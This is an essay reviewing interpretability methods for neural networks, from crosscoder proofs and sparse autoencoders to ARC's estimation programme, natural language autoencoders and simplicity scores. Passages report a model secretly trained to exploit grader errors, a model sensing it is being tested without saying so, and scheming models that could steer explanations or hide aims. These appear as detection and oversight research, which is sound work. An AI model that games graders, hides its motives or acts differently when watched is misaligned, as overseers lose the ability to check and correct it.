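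Gross and colleagues had to write their proofs by hand. As a step towards larger models, *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to derive a proof from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features to reconstruct activations in many layers. For a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, the errors were too large for a useful guarantee about the whole model, but guarantees about single MLP layers (which process each token separately) were still informative. With all its features, the crosscoder recovered on average more than 90% of the first layer's contribution to performance, but only 13% of the last layer's.

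Part of the difficulty was that features interacted. A proof is much shorter if it can consider one feature at a time, but the strongest feature at each neuron supplied on average only 30% of the total input from features. Penalising the other features during training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, though stronger penalties did reduce accuracy. In one crosscoder trained this way, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the full set of features recovered in the middle layer, compared with 10% in an ordinary crosscoder. So at least some of the complexity came from how researchers had described the network, and choosing better features removed it.

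### Graphs with unexplained parts

Researchers who study language models usually rely on evidence weaker than a proof. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, introduced attribution graphs and tested them on an 18-layer language model. Each graph describes how the model arrived at its output for one prompt. The method first replaces the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate them with only a few features active at a time. It then calculates how much each active feature and each word of the prompt contributes directly to later features and to the output. Researchers remove the less influential parts to make the graph readable, then test what remains by changing features and observing the output.

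The transcoder only approximates the layers it replaces. In *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of the method available on PyPI, graphs therefore include "error nodes" as well as features. An error node stands for the part of a layer's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. Adding it back corrects the calculation for that prompt, but nobody knows what the error node represents. A graph can therefore account for all of an output arithmetically and still leave an important step unexplained.

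This correction also applies only to a single prompt. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps a model took, which seems fair. A graph could be very useful for investigating a strange output that somebody has already noticed. It helps less with the rare cases that concern Hendrycks and Hiscott, because people would have to find the right prompt before they could draw the graph.

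*Circuit Tracing*, Knowledge Atlas' notes on this research, reports that only about 25% of prompts gave a satisfying insight. It adds that the graphs don't explain why the model attends to one position rather than another, since the transcoder replaces only the MLP layers, and that they are hard to read when a feature works by preventing an output. That success rate is useful for exploring a model but would be a weak basis for certifying one. It also reflects whether researchers judged that they had learned something, so it doesn't measure how much of the model's calculation the successful graphs captured.

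### Errors in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem as transcoders, because their features only approximate a network's activations. Researchers label the features and usually ignore the remaining error. Ignoring it would be harmless if the error were small and contained nothing the model used. But a low average error doesn't establish that, for much the same reason that Friedman and colleagues' simplified networks could match the original on familiar inputs but fail on unfamiliar ones.

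Sparse autoencoders have had mixed practical results at best. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that Google DeepMind gave them less priority in March 2025 after disappointing results, including doing worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that models may spread some concepts too widely for an autoencoder to isolate, or may not use concepts that people would recognise at all. In either case, the autoencoder's features would describe the model incompletely, but one poor result on a detection task can't show which explanation is true.

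In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested autoencoders and transcoders for five small language models by rewording sentences and comparing the 20 most active features before and after each change. In the layer where the overlap was smallest, replacing one word with a dictionary synonym left about 8 or 9 of the 20 features in place for GPT-2's autoencoder and about 15 for Gemma 2's. After another language model rephrased the whole sentence, about 2 remained for GPT-2 and 10 for Gemma 2. In one example, the features for a request about cultivating a pathogen changed to features about workplace culture, so a safety auditor who relied on them would have let the request through.

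Some of these changes may be correct, because a dictionary synonym can alter a sentence's meaning and the model may treat the new wording differently. In GPT-2, changing a single word altered the predicted next word 21% of the time. The overlap alone therefore doesn't show whether the features misdescribed the model or accurately reflected a change in how it treated the sentence.

For this reason, Ladner and Althoff also measured how far the autoencoder's reconstruction could be from the real activations. Formal verification gave them a guaranteed upper limit on the largest error across a whole region of possible activations, and a search for bad cases gave them a lower limit. Both limits rose in later layers of GPT-2, so the increase did not come only from verification overestimating the error. They had to analyse each layer separately because their method cannot yet follow a set of inputs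 through an entire language model.

Retraining the autoencoder for GPT-2's sixth layer with the verification method in mind lowered the guaranteed limit on the error by about 90%. The retrained autoencoder also used 81% fewer active features, an average of 13.9 at a time. Its descriptions became both shorter and more accurate, which suggests that much of the original error came from how researchers had trained the autoencoder and was not an unavoidable result of brevity.

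Ladner and Althoff could prove that only two or three of the 20 most active features would survive rewording. They attribute this mainly to GPT-2's own sensitivity to small changes in wording. If they are right, a faithful explanation of GPT-2 has to change when the wording does, and a simpler explanation that stayed the same would hide the model's instability.

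## Whether an explanation must be small enough for a human reader

If small changes in wording greatly change GPT-2's output, a faithful account of its behaviour on every input may be too long for anyone to read. This is a problem for Lipton because he assumes that a person has to take in the whole model. Some researchers drop that assumption and give the explanation to an algorithm, or use a second model to examine the network and describe the findings in ordinary language. People then have much less to read, but there is always something they must still understand or take on trust.

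### Explanations for an algorithm

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does theoretical research on keeping AI systems from acting against people's intentions. ARC's goal in 2025, as described in *Competing with sampling*, was to outperform random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. In this work, an explanation is a description of the network's structure in a formal language. *Competing with sampling* allows the explanation to be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, because only an algorithm will use it.

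The algorithm has to estimate

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,C(M(x))\,\big],$$

where $M(x)$ is the network's output on a random input $x$ and $C$ is a rule for scoring outputs. If $C$ gives 1 to a catastrophic output and 0 to any other, this average is the rate of catastrophes. The obvious way to estimate it is to run the network on random inputs and count. But if one input in a million leads to catastrophe, a test of 10,000 inputs has about a 99% chance of finding none.

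ARC wants to deduce a network's average output from its structure, an approach it calls mechanistic estimation. This is easy for the model that averages 10,000 inputs. If each input is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average output is 0.5, and anyone who has the weights can work this out without running the model.

In this programme, an explanation is good if it leads to accurate estimates with little computation. ARC's *AlgZoo* compares an estimate's mean squared error with the computation it takes. Estimating a rate $p$ by sampling $n$ runs has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/n$. With a rate of 10% and 100 runs, that is 0.0009, or a typical error of three percentage points. ARC conjectures that, for any given amount of computation, a mechanistic method with suitable advice can do at least as well as sampling, and calls this the matching sampling principle. The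 advice comes from the explanation. The explanation's size still matters because a computer has to process it within the available computation, but human memory no longer limits it.

So far the results mostly concern problems simpler than trained networks. ARC reports methods that compete with sampling on three types of randomly generated problem. One is finding the share of true-or-false assignments that satisfy a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". Each condition fails for one assignment in eight, so if 20 conditions were independent, $(7/8)^{20}$, or about 7%, of assignments would satisfy them all. This estimate doesn't require trying any assignments, but it needs correcting because conditions that share variables aren't independent.

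A researcher affiliated with ARC writes in the comments on *ARC progress update matching sampling* that the post's method covers neural networks with a single hidden layer and that work on deeper networks is under way. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's research, reports that methods which use a network's internals can beat naive sampling at estimating rare outputs. The team has since moved to networks with random weights. *Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, a personal note on the programme, lists trained networks as a separate goal, where the explanation must develop alongside the network using the same amount of compute. AlgZoo's subtitle describes its models, which all have fewer than 1,500 parameters, as uninterpreted. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director calls the programme "an ambitious bet", which seems right.

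ARC plans to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train the model against the problems this reveals. Even if this succeeds, people will still have to understand what is being estimated well enough to define good and bad outputs with mathematical precision. If the definition omits some kind of harm, an accurate estimate will omit it too. People also need a reason to believe the estimator. ARC supported work by Gross and colleagues on compact proofs, which are easier to trust than estimates because a computer can check each step.

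Finding the explanation is another difficulty. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, a post that criticises the programme, considers a model that schemes, meaning it hides its real aims. An explanation with limited capacity would have to use some of it on the scheming, which contributes nothing to the model's performance, while ignoring other things that also contribute nothing. The post's author saw no way to ensure this. A reply from someone who had returned to ARC says that the answers are much clearer in 2026, though not necessarily more comforting.

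A less radical change is to keep models readable but design them for AI agents to read. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) adapts properties that help people, such as sparsity, to suit language models, and uses language models to test the results. Higher scores on these tests were associated with better performance on later tasks, but it is unclear how well the tests measure what people would understand. Simplicity still means being easy for a given reader to understand, but the reader is now a machine. The person who relies on the agent only has to judge whether its conclusions are right.

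### Automatic labels for neurons

Language models can also interpret a network on people's behalf. As Šekrst and Geld recount in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the labelling of individual neurons in 2023. A model examined the text that most strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 and labelled the neuron with what the examples had in common. The researchers scored each label by how well it predicted the neuron's activity on further text.

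Such a label can predict well and still be wrong about what the neuron does. Suppose a neuron responds to French words, but most of the test passages that contain French words are about food. The label "text about food" might then score well, but it would fail on an English recipe. Bills and colleagues acknowledged this problem. Researchers later used the same approach to label the features of sparse autoencoders, and Heap and colleagues found that even features of random networks can receive good scores.

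### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation in a few short passages, without first dividing it into features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic. It uses two language models, both adapted from the one under study. The verbaliser receives the activation at one token in one layer and writes a description. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. Training goes as follows:

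1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a language model is probably "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.
2. The verbaliser then writes its own descriptions of new activations, and the reconstructor converts them back into numbers.
3. The reconstructor adjusts its weights to reduce the error. The verbaliser earns a higher reward for descriptions that led to smaller errors, minus a penalty for drifting from its initial style.

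If $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activation, the score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}.$$

A system that always guessed the average would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. The first step typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. A score of 0.7 doesn't mean 70% of the claims in a description are true. The reward also doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs without the first step, the descriptions became garbled while the score rose. The finished versions show little sign of a private code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

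Each description is short enough for anyone to read, but there is one for every token. At about 500 tokens per description, a 10,000-token transcript would produce 5 million tokens of explanation for a single layer, which would take roughly 250 hours to read at 250 words a minute. In practice, people read a small sample or have another model search the descriptions.

Many of the details are also false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions' claims about the text the model was reading and found a substantial rate of false claims, which stayed roughly flat during training. One critic puts Anthropic's measured rates at 35% to 75%. Claims about a text's general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred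 across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers recommend reading for repeated themes.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to reduce the false claims in the descriptions produced by an NLA for Qwen3-8B, an open model. They had another model reward claims it could verify and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer false claims, but apparently only because they became vague. For instance, one description said "academic event" instead of naming the wrong university as the host. Adding the reward for only the last 50 rounds improved accuracy with little loss of detail.

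Despite these errors, NLAs have been useful for investigating unwanted model behavior. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Its NLA descriptions kept mentioning Russian well before the answer began, even before the word "vodka" in the message. Researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated the question but not the answer in some training examples, and they found such examples. In another test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had secretly trained to exploit errors in how a second model graded its answers. Agents with an NLA could find the cause without seeing the training data, whereas sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

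### What a good reconstruction establishes

Šekrst and Geld argue that the training score measures whether a description identifies an activation, not whether it explains what the activation does. They imagine a description that makes two claims: that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. If so, deleting the second claim, or replacing it with a false one whose wording affects the reconstruction similarly, would barely change the score.

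Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that truth matters to the score, because removing true claims increased the error more than removing false ones. But the pattern was noisy, and all the claims were about the text, not the model's processing. Šekrst and Geld add that false claims close to the text's subject also mattered more than unrelated ones, which is expected if the score measures closeness to the subject.

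Changing the model's activations is a better test. When the system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward and a user asked for an odd number, Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the NLA's description, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often. They take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state could equally be a representation of the instructions. I think the experiment is evidence that information about reward influenced the answer, but it can't settle whether "belief" is the right word.

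Šekrst and Geld propose reporting claims that identify a state separately from claims about what it does, and treating the latter as hypotheses until they pass a test of this kind. This would be useful, though some phrases make both kinds of claim. It would also correct the impression left by Anthropic's announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which describes the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text. The technical paper is more cautious and suggests using the method to generate hypotheses that other methods can check.

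A broader criticism is that NLAs are more expressive than simpler methods but less trustworthy. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, so it can report very little, but it also has little capacity to add anything that isn't in the activation. A verbaliser is a full language model, so it can draw its own inferences and describe something the activation doesn't contain. The critic proposes a soft preference for simplicity, in which researchers use complex methods only where simple ones don't solve the problem, and trust a method less the more complex it is.

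The first half of this proposal is sensible. The second half is a fair rule when there is no other evidence, but complexity is only a stand-in for a lack of testing, as the critic concedes. People trust AlphaFold, a very complex system that predicts the shapes of proteins, because they can compare its predictions with laboratory measurements. Simple methods can also mislead. One person who replied to the criticism had read the attention weights of a small transformer directly and concluded that it had learned the grammar of quotation marks and brackets, but testing it on a few sentences showed that it hadn't.

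### Explanation as a conversation

An explanation can also be given in parts. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model teach its user about itself over a conversation. It would keep track of what the user knows, clarify points without being asked, and adjust its explanations to the user's mistakes. For example, a chess model might detect that a player understands sacrifices but not long-term positional play, and set puzzles accordingly. This would extend the work with AlphaZero and grandmasters.

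This relaxes Lipton's requirement, because the user doesn't have to contemplate everything at once and can gradually build up familiar chunks. The user still needs to form a mental model of the machine. Kim and colleagues suggest testing that model by forward simulation, such as asking whether the user can predict which new answers the machine would rate as good. The paper proposes the approach but reports no experiments. They expect evaluation to be hard because the user's replies are part of the method, so no two people receive the same explanation.

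They accept that conversation may give an incomplete picture, because a user learns only about the topics that come up and a deceptive model could steer the discussion away from others. They therefore think methods that inspect a model's internals may suit high-stakes uses better. They also suggest combining the two by altering a model's internals while it explains what has changed, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A false account would then have to fit the effects the researchers can see. But even an honest model may give a wrong explanation of its own behavior.

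Existing systems that answer questions about activations show that the wording of a question is another risk. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) report in *Activation Oracles* that models trained for this task handled unfamiliar kinds of question and matched or beat other methods on auditing tests. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained similar models with a simpler recipe and found that rewording a question could shift scores by about 10% in either direction. A question can also lead the model to invent a plausible answer. Someone who asks whether a network thinks the user is Russian has already suggested an answer, whereas the NLA mentioned Russian without prompting.

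### Whether the explainer needs explaining

All these language-model explainers face the objection that they only move the complexity somewhere else. The verbaliser for Qwen3-8B is about as large as Qwen3-8B, and the reconstructor has about two thirds as many layers as Qwen3-8B, so explaining a model with 8 billion parameters takes roughly 13 billion more. If people can't trust a network until they understand it, they would seem to need a second explainer to understand the first, and so on.

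The regress stops early for proofs, because a small, well-understood program can check a proof even if nobody understands the system that produced it. ARC's estimates are an intermediate case, since people could understand the estimating algorithm without understanding the explanation it uses. A description in English has no such checker, so its defenders must instead argue that people can validate an explainer by its predictions, as they do with AlphaFold.

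I think this reply is right in principle, because understanding an explanation and having good reason to believe it are different requirements. But it makes trust depend on test results, which are mixed for NLAs. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. With almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, it guessed better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. So the NLA revealed information that the model held but could not reliably report.

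NLAs have done worse at predicting what a model would do in other circumstances, which is closer to what people expect of an explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests claims that a specific edit to a prompt would change how often a behaviour occurs. One claim was that renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" would change how often a model misstated the function's range. The researchers made each edit and counted a claim as true if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it moved by 15 or less. Bazzani and Mossing report that NLAs and several other methods based on activations did no better than reading the transcript alone. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would do if the prompt were different, in which case a better verbaliser wouldn't help.

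The training score can't replace these tests. As training continued, Bazzani and Mossing's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) became better at reconstruction but worse at revealing how the model had solved mathematics problems. One successful test also can't cover every later version of a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA still reconstructs activations well when the original model has been lightly retrained, but this doesn't show that the NLA's descriptions remain true.

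Validation is hardest for hidden motives, because nobody has the right answers to check an explanation against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. Signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced a suspicion. As expected, the signs became more frequent when the researchers strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested, and less frequent when they weakened it. Šekrst and Geld object that this shows only that some state distinguishes tests from ordinary use, and that the state could be a response to artificial wording. Researchers can plant a secret in a model and see whether an explainer finds it, as in the auditing test, but a secret that arose by itself might look different.

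Error rates also matter more when what people are looking for is rare. In Bazzani and Mossing's test for fabricated answers, about 1% of descriptions of honest transcripts set off a false alarm. Suppose that one description in 1,000 comes from a fabricated answer and that the NLA catches half of these. Among 100,000 descriptions, it would raise 50 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about 95% of the alarms would be wrong. People could still use the alarms to decide which transcripts to read first. They would need to know the verbaliser's error rate to do this, but they wouldn't have to understand the verbaliser itself.

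## What the claim asks of explanation methods

To measure how often an explainer is wrong, researchers first have to decide what would count as a mistake. The same goes for any method that is supposed to make a neural network interpretable, if its developers follow Lipton's rule in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* of fixing a definition and showing that a post-hoc explanation meets its goal. Anyone who offers an explanation method should therefore state:

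1. which sense of interpretability they mean
2. whether they are explaining the whole model, a part of it or a single output
3. who will use the explanation, and for what
4. how they measure simplicity
5. how much error they accept.

### From Lipton's rule to the five statements

If a model is interpretable only when a person can simulate it, explaining a network that is too large to simulate doesn't make it interpretable, because the network still has all its parameters. Anyone who says that a method makes such a network interpretable must mean something else, perhaps that people can read a smaller model in its place or predict its answers from a description. They should also say whether they are calling the model, its behaviour or the explanation simple.

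The evidence also has to cover the right inputs, which depend on what the method explains. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) distinguish global interpretability (knowing what patterns a model follows in general) from local interpretability (knowing the reasons for one decision). A rejected loan applicant needs the reasons for their rejection, but someone checking the lender for discrimination needs the general pattern, which an accurate heat map or list of reasons for one case doesn't supply.

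An objective usually involves a person with a task. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that someone making a decision at a patient's bedside has little time to read an explanation, while a scientist may be willing to spend hours on one. They also suggest that specialists may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one. If so, we can't judge whether an explanation is simple enough without knowing who will read it.

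Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, go further and ask researchers to name the decision that an explanation should change. A developer might use an account of a network's internal mechanism to repair the network. A radiologist wants to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, and a policymaker needs a summary of how the whole system complies with the rules. At a 2025 workshop on such practical uses, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who thought the work was not actionable enough. Orgad and colleagues don't require every study to have an immediate use, and they defend exploratory research. That is compatible with Lipton's rule, which applies to people who claim that a method already makes something interpretable.

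Since measures of simplicity can disagree, developers should choose one before they see the results. Otherwise they can pick whichever one favours their method.

Finally, showing that an explanation meets its objective requires saying what would count as failure. An error limit does this for claims about a model's outputs, but claims about causes need more. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) ask researchers who say that part of a network causes a behaviour to list the assumptions behind that conclusion. Researchers should test each core assumption, show how the conclusion would change if it were false, or say what finding would count against it. For example, copying activations into one part of a network may change the output, but the effect could run through a normally inactive path. The measured effect would then be real, but it wouldn't identify the mechanism the network ordinarily uses.

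Lin and Liu looked for a dedicated section on such assumptions in 30 interpretability papers and found none. Their coders read only abstracts and basic details, so they could have missed a section in the main text. A separate check of the main text of ten papers also found none, although six partly discussed their assumptions. Neither sample was random. The audit is better evidence that such sections are uncommon than that the field has none.

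### A score for simplicity

One common way to explain a single output is to give each input feature a number, called an attribution, for how much it contributed. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, propose a measure of how complex such an explanation is. If feature $i$ has attribution $a_i$, its share of the total is

$$p_i = \frac{|a_i|}{\sum_j |a_j|},$$

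and the complexity score is the entropy of the shares,

$$C = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

The score is 0 when one feature has all the attribution, and it is highest, at $\ln d$, when all $d$ features have equal shares.

Suppose an explanation covers four features with shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The large share adds $-0.97 \ln 0.97 \approx 0.030$ to the score, and each small one adds $-0.01 \ln 0.01 \approx 0.046$. The total is about 0.17 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Four equal shares give $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats. Raising $e$ to the power of the score gives the equivalent number of equally important features, which is about 1.2 for the unequal shares and 4 for the equal ones.

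The ranking is sensible, but the three minor features have 3% of the attribution and account for more than 80% of the first score. A reader who ignored them would find the explanation simpler than the score suggests. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of such measures, calls the entropy score computationally convenient but warns that it may not match how people think of complexity.

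A larger limitation is that the score depends only on the shares of attribution, so it would be 0 even for an explanation that put all the attribution on a feature the model never used. Bhatt and colleagues therefore treat low complexity as one of three criteria. To test faithfulness, they replace groups of features with baseline values and measure how well the changes in output correlate with the groups' total attributions. They also want low sensitivity, meaning that similar inputs with the same output should have similar explanations. An explanation that always put all the attribution on the first feature would score perfectly on complexity and sensitivity, so only the faithfulness test could detect the problem.

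The score can also be high when a model's behaviour is simple to describe. If a model averages four inputs that all have the same value, an accurate explanation gives them equal shares and gets the worst possible score for four inputs, 1.39. With 10,000 such inputs the score is 9.21, even though "it returns the average" describes the model completely in both cases. The score also depends on how the input is divided. If an image's resolution is doubled, and each pixel's attribution is split equally among the four identical pixels that replace it, the score rises by 1.39 even though the explanation highlights the same parts of the image. Scores are therefore comparable only between explanations that use the same features.

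Bhatt and colleagues also show that a better score doesn't require a simpler model. They combined several explanations of one handwritten digit, and their most effective procedure lowered the score from 3.69 to 3.21 without changing the network. This is roughly equivalent to going from 40 equally important pixels to 25. The combined explanation is guaranteed to score no higher than any of the originals, but it may be less faithful. They note that an explanation with the lowest possible score would put all the attribution on a single pixel, which would rarely tell anyone much about a digit. They leave optimising several criteria at once to later work.

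*What Makes a Good Explanation?* describes another measure, Nguyen and Martínez's "effective complexity", as the smallest number of important features one can keep without the expected loss in performance exceeding a chosen tolerance. This limit makes it harder to get a good score by naming one irrelevant feature, because keeping only that feature would usually reduce performance too much. Calculating the measure takes more work because it requires testing the model with features missing.

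The entropy score is still in use. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate speech detection in English and Portuguese, reports it alongside a Gini index, which is higher when fewer words have most of the attribution. Reporting both is useful if they give different results for a particular explanation, but both measure concentration, so they can't replace a test of faithfulness.

### What simple explanations go along with

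If low complexity were generally a good sign, simple explanations should come from good models, occur on easy inputs, or at least agree with the reasons people give. *Simplicity is not as simple as you think*, a 2025 workshop paper by Sinha, Mickus and colleagues, tests all three possibilities by applying the entropy score to explanations of 24 versions of the language model BERT. It uses base-2 logarithms, so 0.17 nats becomes 0.24 bits and 1.39 nats becomes 2 bits.

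On each of four datasets, covering film reviews, hate speech and whether one sentence follows from another, explanations of the most accurate classifier were more complex than those of the least accurate, by 0.30 to 0.74 standard deviations. This compares only two classifiers on each dataset, and they may have differed in other ways, such as size. Within the same models, explanations on three of the datasets tended to be simpler when the model gave the label a higher probability, but on the film reviews they tended to be more complex. The result is a reason not to choose a model by the simplicity of its explanations, but it doesn't establish that more accurate models always have more complex explanations.

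A further test used a dataset that records how much people disagree about the label for each pair of sentences. For 67 of 72 classifiers, the complexity of the model's explanation had no reliable relationship with this disagreement, and for the other five the correlation was only about 0.1. A short explanation may therefore accompany an input that people find hard to label, so its brevity is not a sign that the case was clear.

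The evidence on whether simpler explanations match human reasons is less one-sided. In the hate speech dataset, three annotators had marked the words that led them to their decisions. Simpler explanations tended to be closer to these marks, with average correlations from 0.27 to 0.70 depending on how the researchers combined the annotators' answers. But random baselines also produced significant correlations, averaging between 0.10 and 0.23 for shuffled marks, so some of the apparent agreement comes from the way the comparison works. The abstract of *Simplicity isn't as simple as you think* concludes that simpler explanations need not align with human reasons. That is correct, although the highest correlation is too far above its shuffled counterpart for the comparison method to explain the whole association.

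Sinha and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations to three annotators, who agreed closely about which was simpler. This was expected, since the instructions defined "simpler" as giving weight to fewer words. The annotators agreed much less about which explanation emphasised the right words or was easier to understand. Their choices of the simpler explanation were only weakly associated with their choices on the other two questions (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27). Three annotators are too few to settle how well the score predicts understanding, but the result gives no reason to assume that it does.

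The researchers advise against optimising explanations for simplicity. That seems right when this score is used alone, but it would be too strong as a rule about simplicity in general, because a low score can still help in choosing between equally faithful explanations.

### When a score can replace a test with people

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation:

- **Application-grounded.** The people who will use an explanation try it on their real task. Doctors might diagnose patients with its help, and researchers would count the errors they caught.
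- **Human-grounded.** People do a simplified task that keeps what matters about the real one. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output, or say what would have to change for the output to be different.
- **Functionally grounded.** No people take part. Researchers use a formal measure, such as the entropy score or the depth of a tree, as a proxy for the quality of an explanation.

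The levels differ in cost and in what they can show. Doctors' time is expensive, but a trial with doctors directly tests whether the explanation works as intended. A test with members of the public is cheaper and can isolate one factor, such as time pressure, but its results may not apply in a hospital. A formal measure can be applied to a million explanations at almost no cost.

In their view, a formal measure is most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated it. Suppose such experiments had shown that nurses can reliably use lists of up to ten rules. A researcher who shortened a list from 15 rules to eight, with no loss of faithfulness, could then reasonably claim, without running a new trial, to have made it more usable for nurses. But the validation applies only to the use that was tested. In the experiments on apartment prices, the number of features would have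 been a fair proxy for how well people predicted a model's output when they could see its weights, but a poor one for how well they corrected its mistakes.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow a proxy when a method is not yet mature, or when an experiment with people would be unethical. These are good reasons to postpone or avoid a trial, but they don't make the proxy more accurate. Claims based on a proxy must therefore be modest, in line with Doshi-Velez and Kim's general advice that a claim match the type of evaluation. A team that has measured only entropy can say that its explanations have lower entropy, but not yet that anyone understands them better.

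### An invented report on one method

Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to mark patients' messages as urgent or not urgent. A company sells a method that describes the network as a list of features, such as "mentions trouble breathing", each with a weight. The list predicts "urgent" when the weights of the features in a message add up to more than a fixed threshold. Before testing it, the company makes this claim:

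> A list of 20 features shows what the network has learned to treat as urgent. At any hospital that installs the network, the list's results differ from the network's on at most 5% of messages, and the list helps supervising nurses predict what the network will do.

This claim is about a post-hoc explanation of the network's decisions on all messages, with nurses as the readers and a limit on error. The company measures simplicity by the number of features and the number of words needed to define them.

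The tests follow recommendations in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), which matches common errors in interpretability research with ways to catch them. The paper advises researchers to try an explanation on new kinds of input, run the method on a random model and report cases where it failed. Each error rate below comes from 2,000 messages that the company didn't use to write the list. The testers adjusted the random network's cut-off so that the network also marks 20% of messages urgent.

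| Features in the list | Error on the hospital's usual messages | Error on another hospital's messages | Error when explaining a random network | Words to define the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always "not urgent") | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 5 | 12% | 15% | 18% | 60 |
| 20 | 4% | 9% | 16% | 400 |
| 80 | 3% | 6% | 13% | 2,400 |

On the usual messages, the 20-feature list is within the 5% limit. With 2,000 messages, the margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points, so the true figure is probably between 3.1% and 4.9%. A test on 200 messages could not have supported the claim, because its margin would have been about 2.7 points. If the company had needed 80 features to get below 5%, its claim about a list of 20 would have failed. The hospital could see that failure if the company published every row, but not if it published only the best one.

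The overall error rate can also hide the errors that matter most. The list disagrees with the network on 80 of the 2,000 messages. If 60 of these are among the 400 that the network marks urgent, the list misses 15% of the urgent messages, although its overall error rate is 4%. A hospital that cares mainly about urgent cases should have asked for a separate limit on errors in those cases.

Part of the claim fails for messages from another hospital. The error there is 9%, and even using 80 features only reduces it to 6%. Perhaps the second hospital treats more children, and the network responds to words that were rare in the messages used to make the list. The company can no longer say "any hospital", but it can restrict its claim to the first hospital or write a new list for the second.

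The method does badly on the random network, with 16% error against 20% for a list that always predicts "not urgent", so its success on the trained network is some evidence that training produced these features. If the error had been 4% on both networks, the list would still predict the trained network well, but the company couldn't use that accuracy to argue that the features came from training. In either case, the trained network might respond to "ambulance" while the list uses "mentions trouble breathing", because the two often occur together. To check, the testers could remove one from a message, leave the other in place and see whether the network's decision changes.

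Long definitions could make even a list of 20 features long to read. At 20 words each, the definitions take less than two minutes to read, but if each had needed 200 words of conditions and exceptions, they would have totaled 4,000 words. The definitions could also be misleading. To check this, the testers could have nurses mark the messages each definition applies to, then compare their marks with the method's. If the marks often differed, the 4% error would apply only when a computer uses the list, not when a nurse does.

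In the last test, forward simulation, three groups of nurses see the same ten decisions by the network, then predict its decisions on 30 new messages, half of which it marks urgent. One group also gets the list. Another gets half a page of notes by a colleague who read 200 of the network's decisions, because Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing a method with explanations that people write. The third group gets only the ten decisions.

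| Help available | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 70% |
| Ten decisions and the colleague's notes | 83% |
| Ten decisions and the 20-feature list | 84% |

Someone who applied the list perfectly would be right about 92% of the time on an even mixture of urgent and other messages, so the nurses lose some accuracy in applying it, but it still helps them. If they had scored 71% with the list, the claim that it helps nurses predict the network would have failed, however small the errors in the other tests. The stronger claim that the hospital needs this method does fail, because the colleague's notes work about as well.

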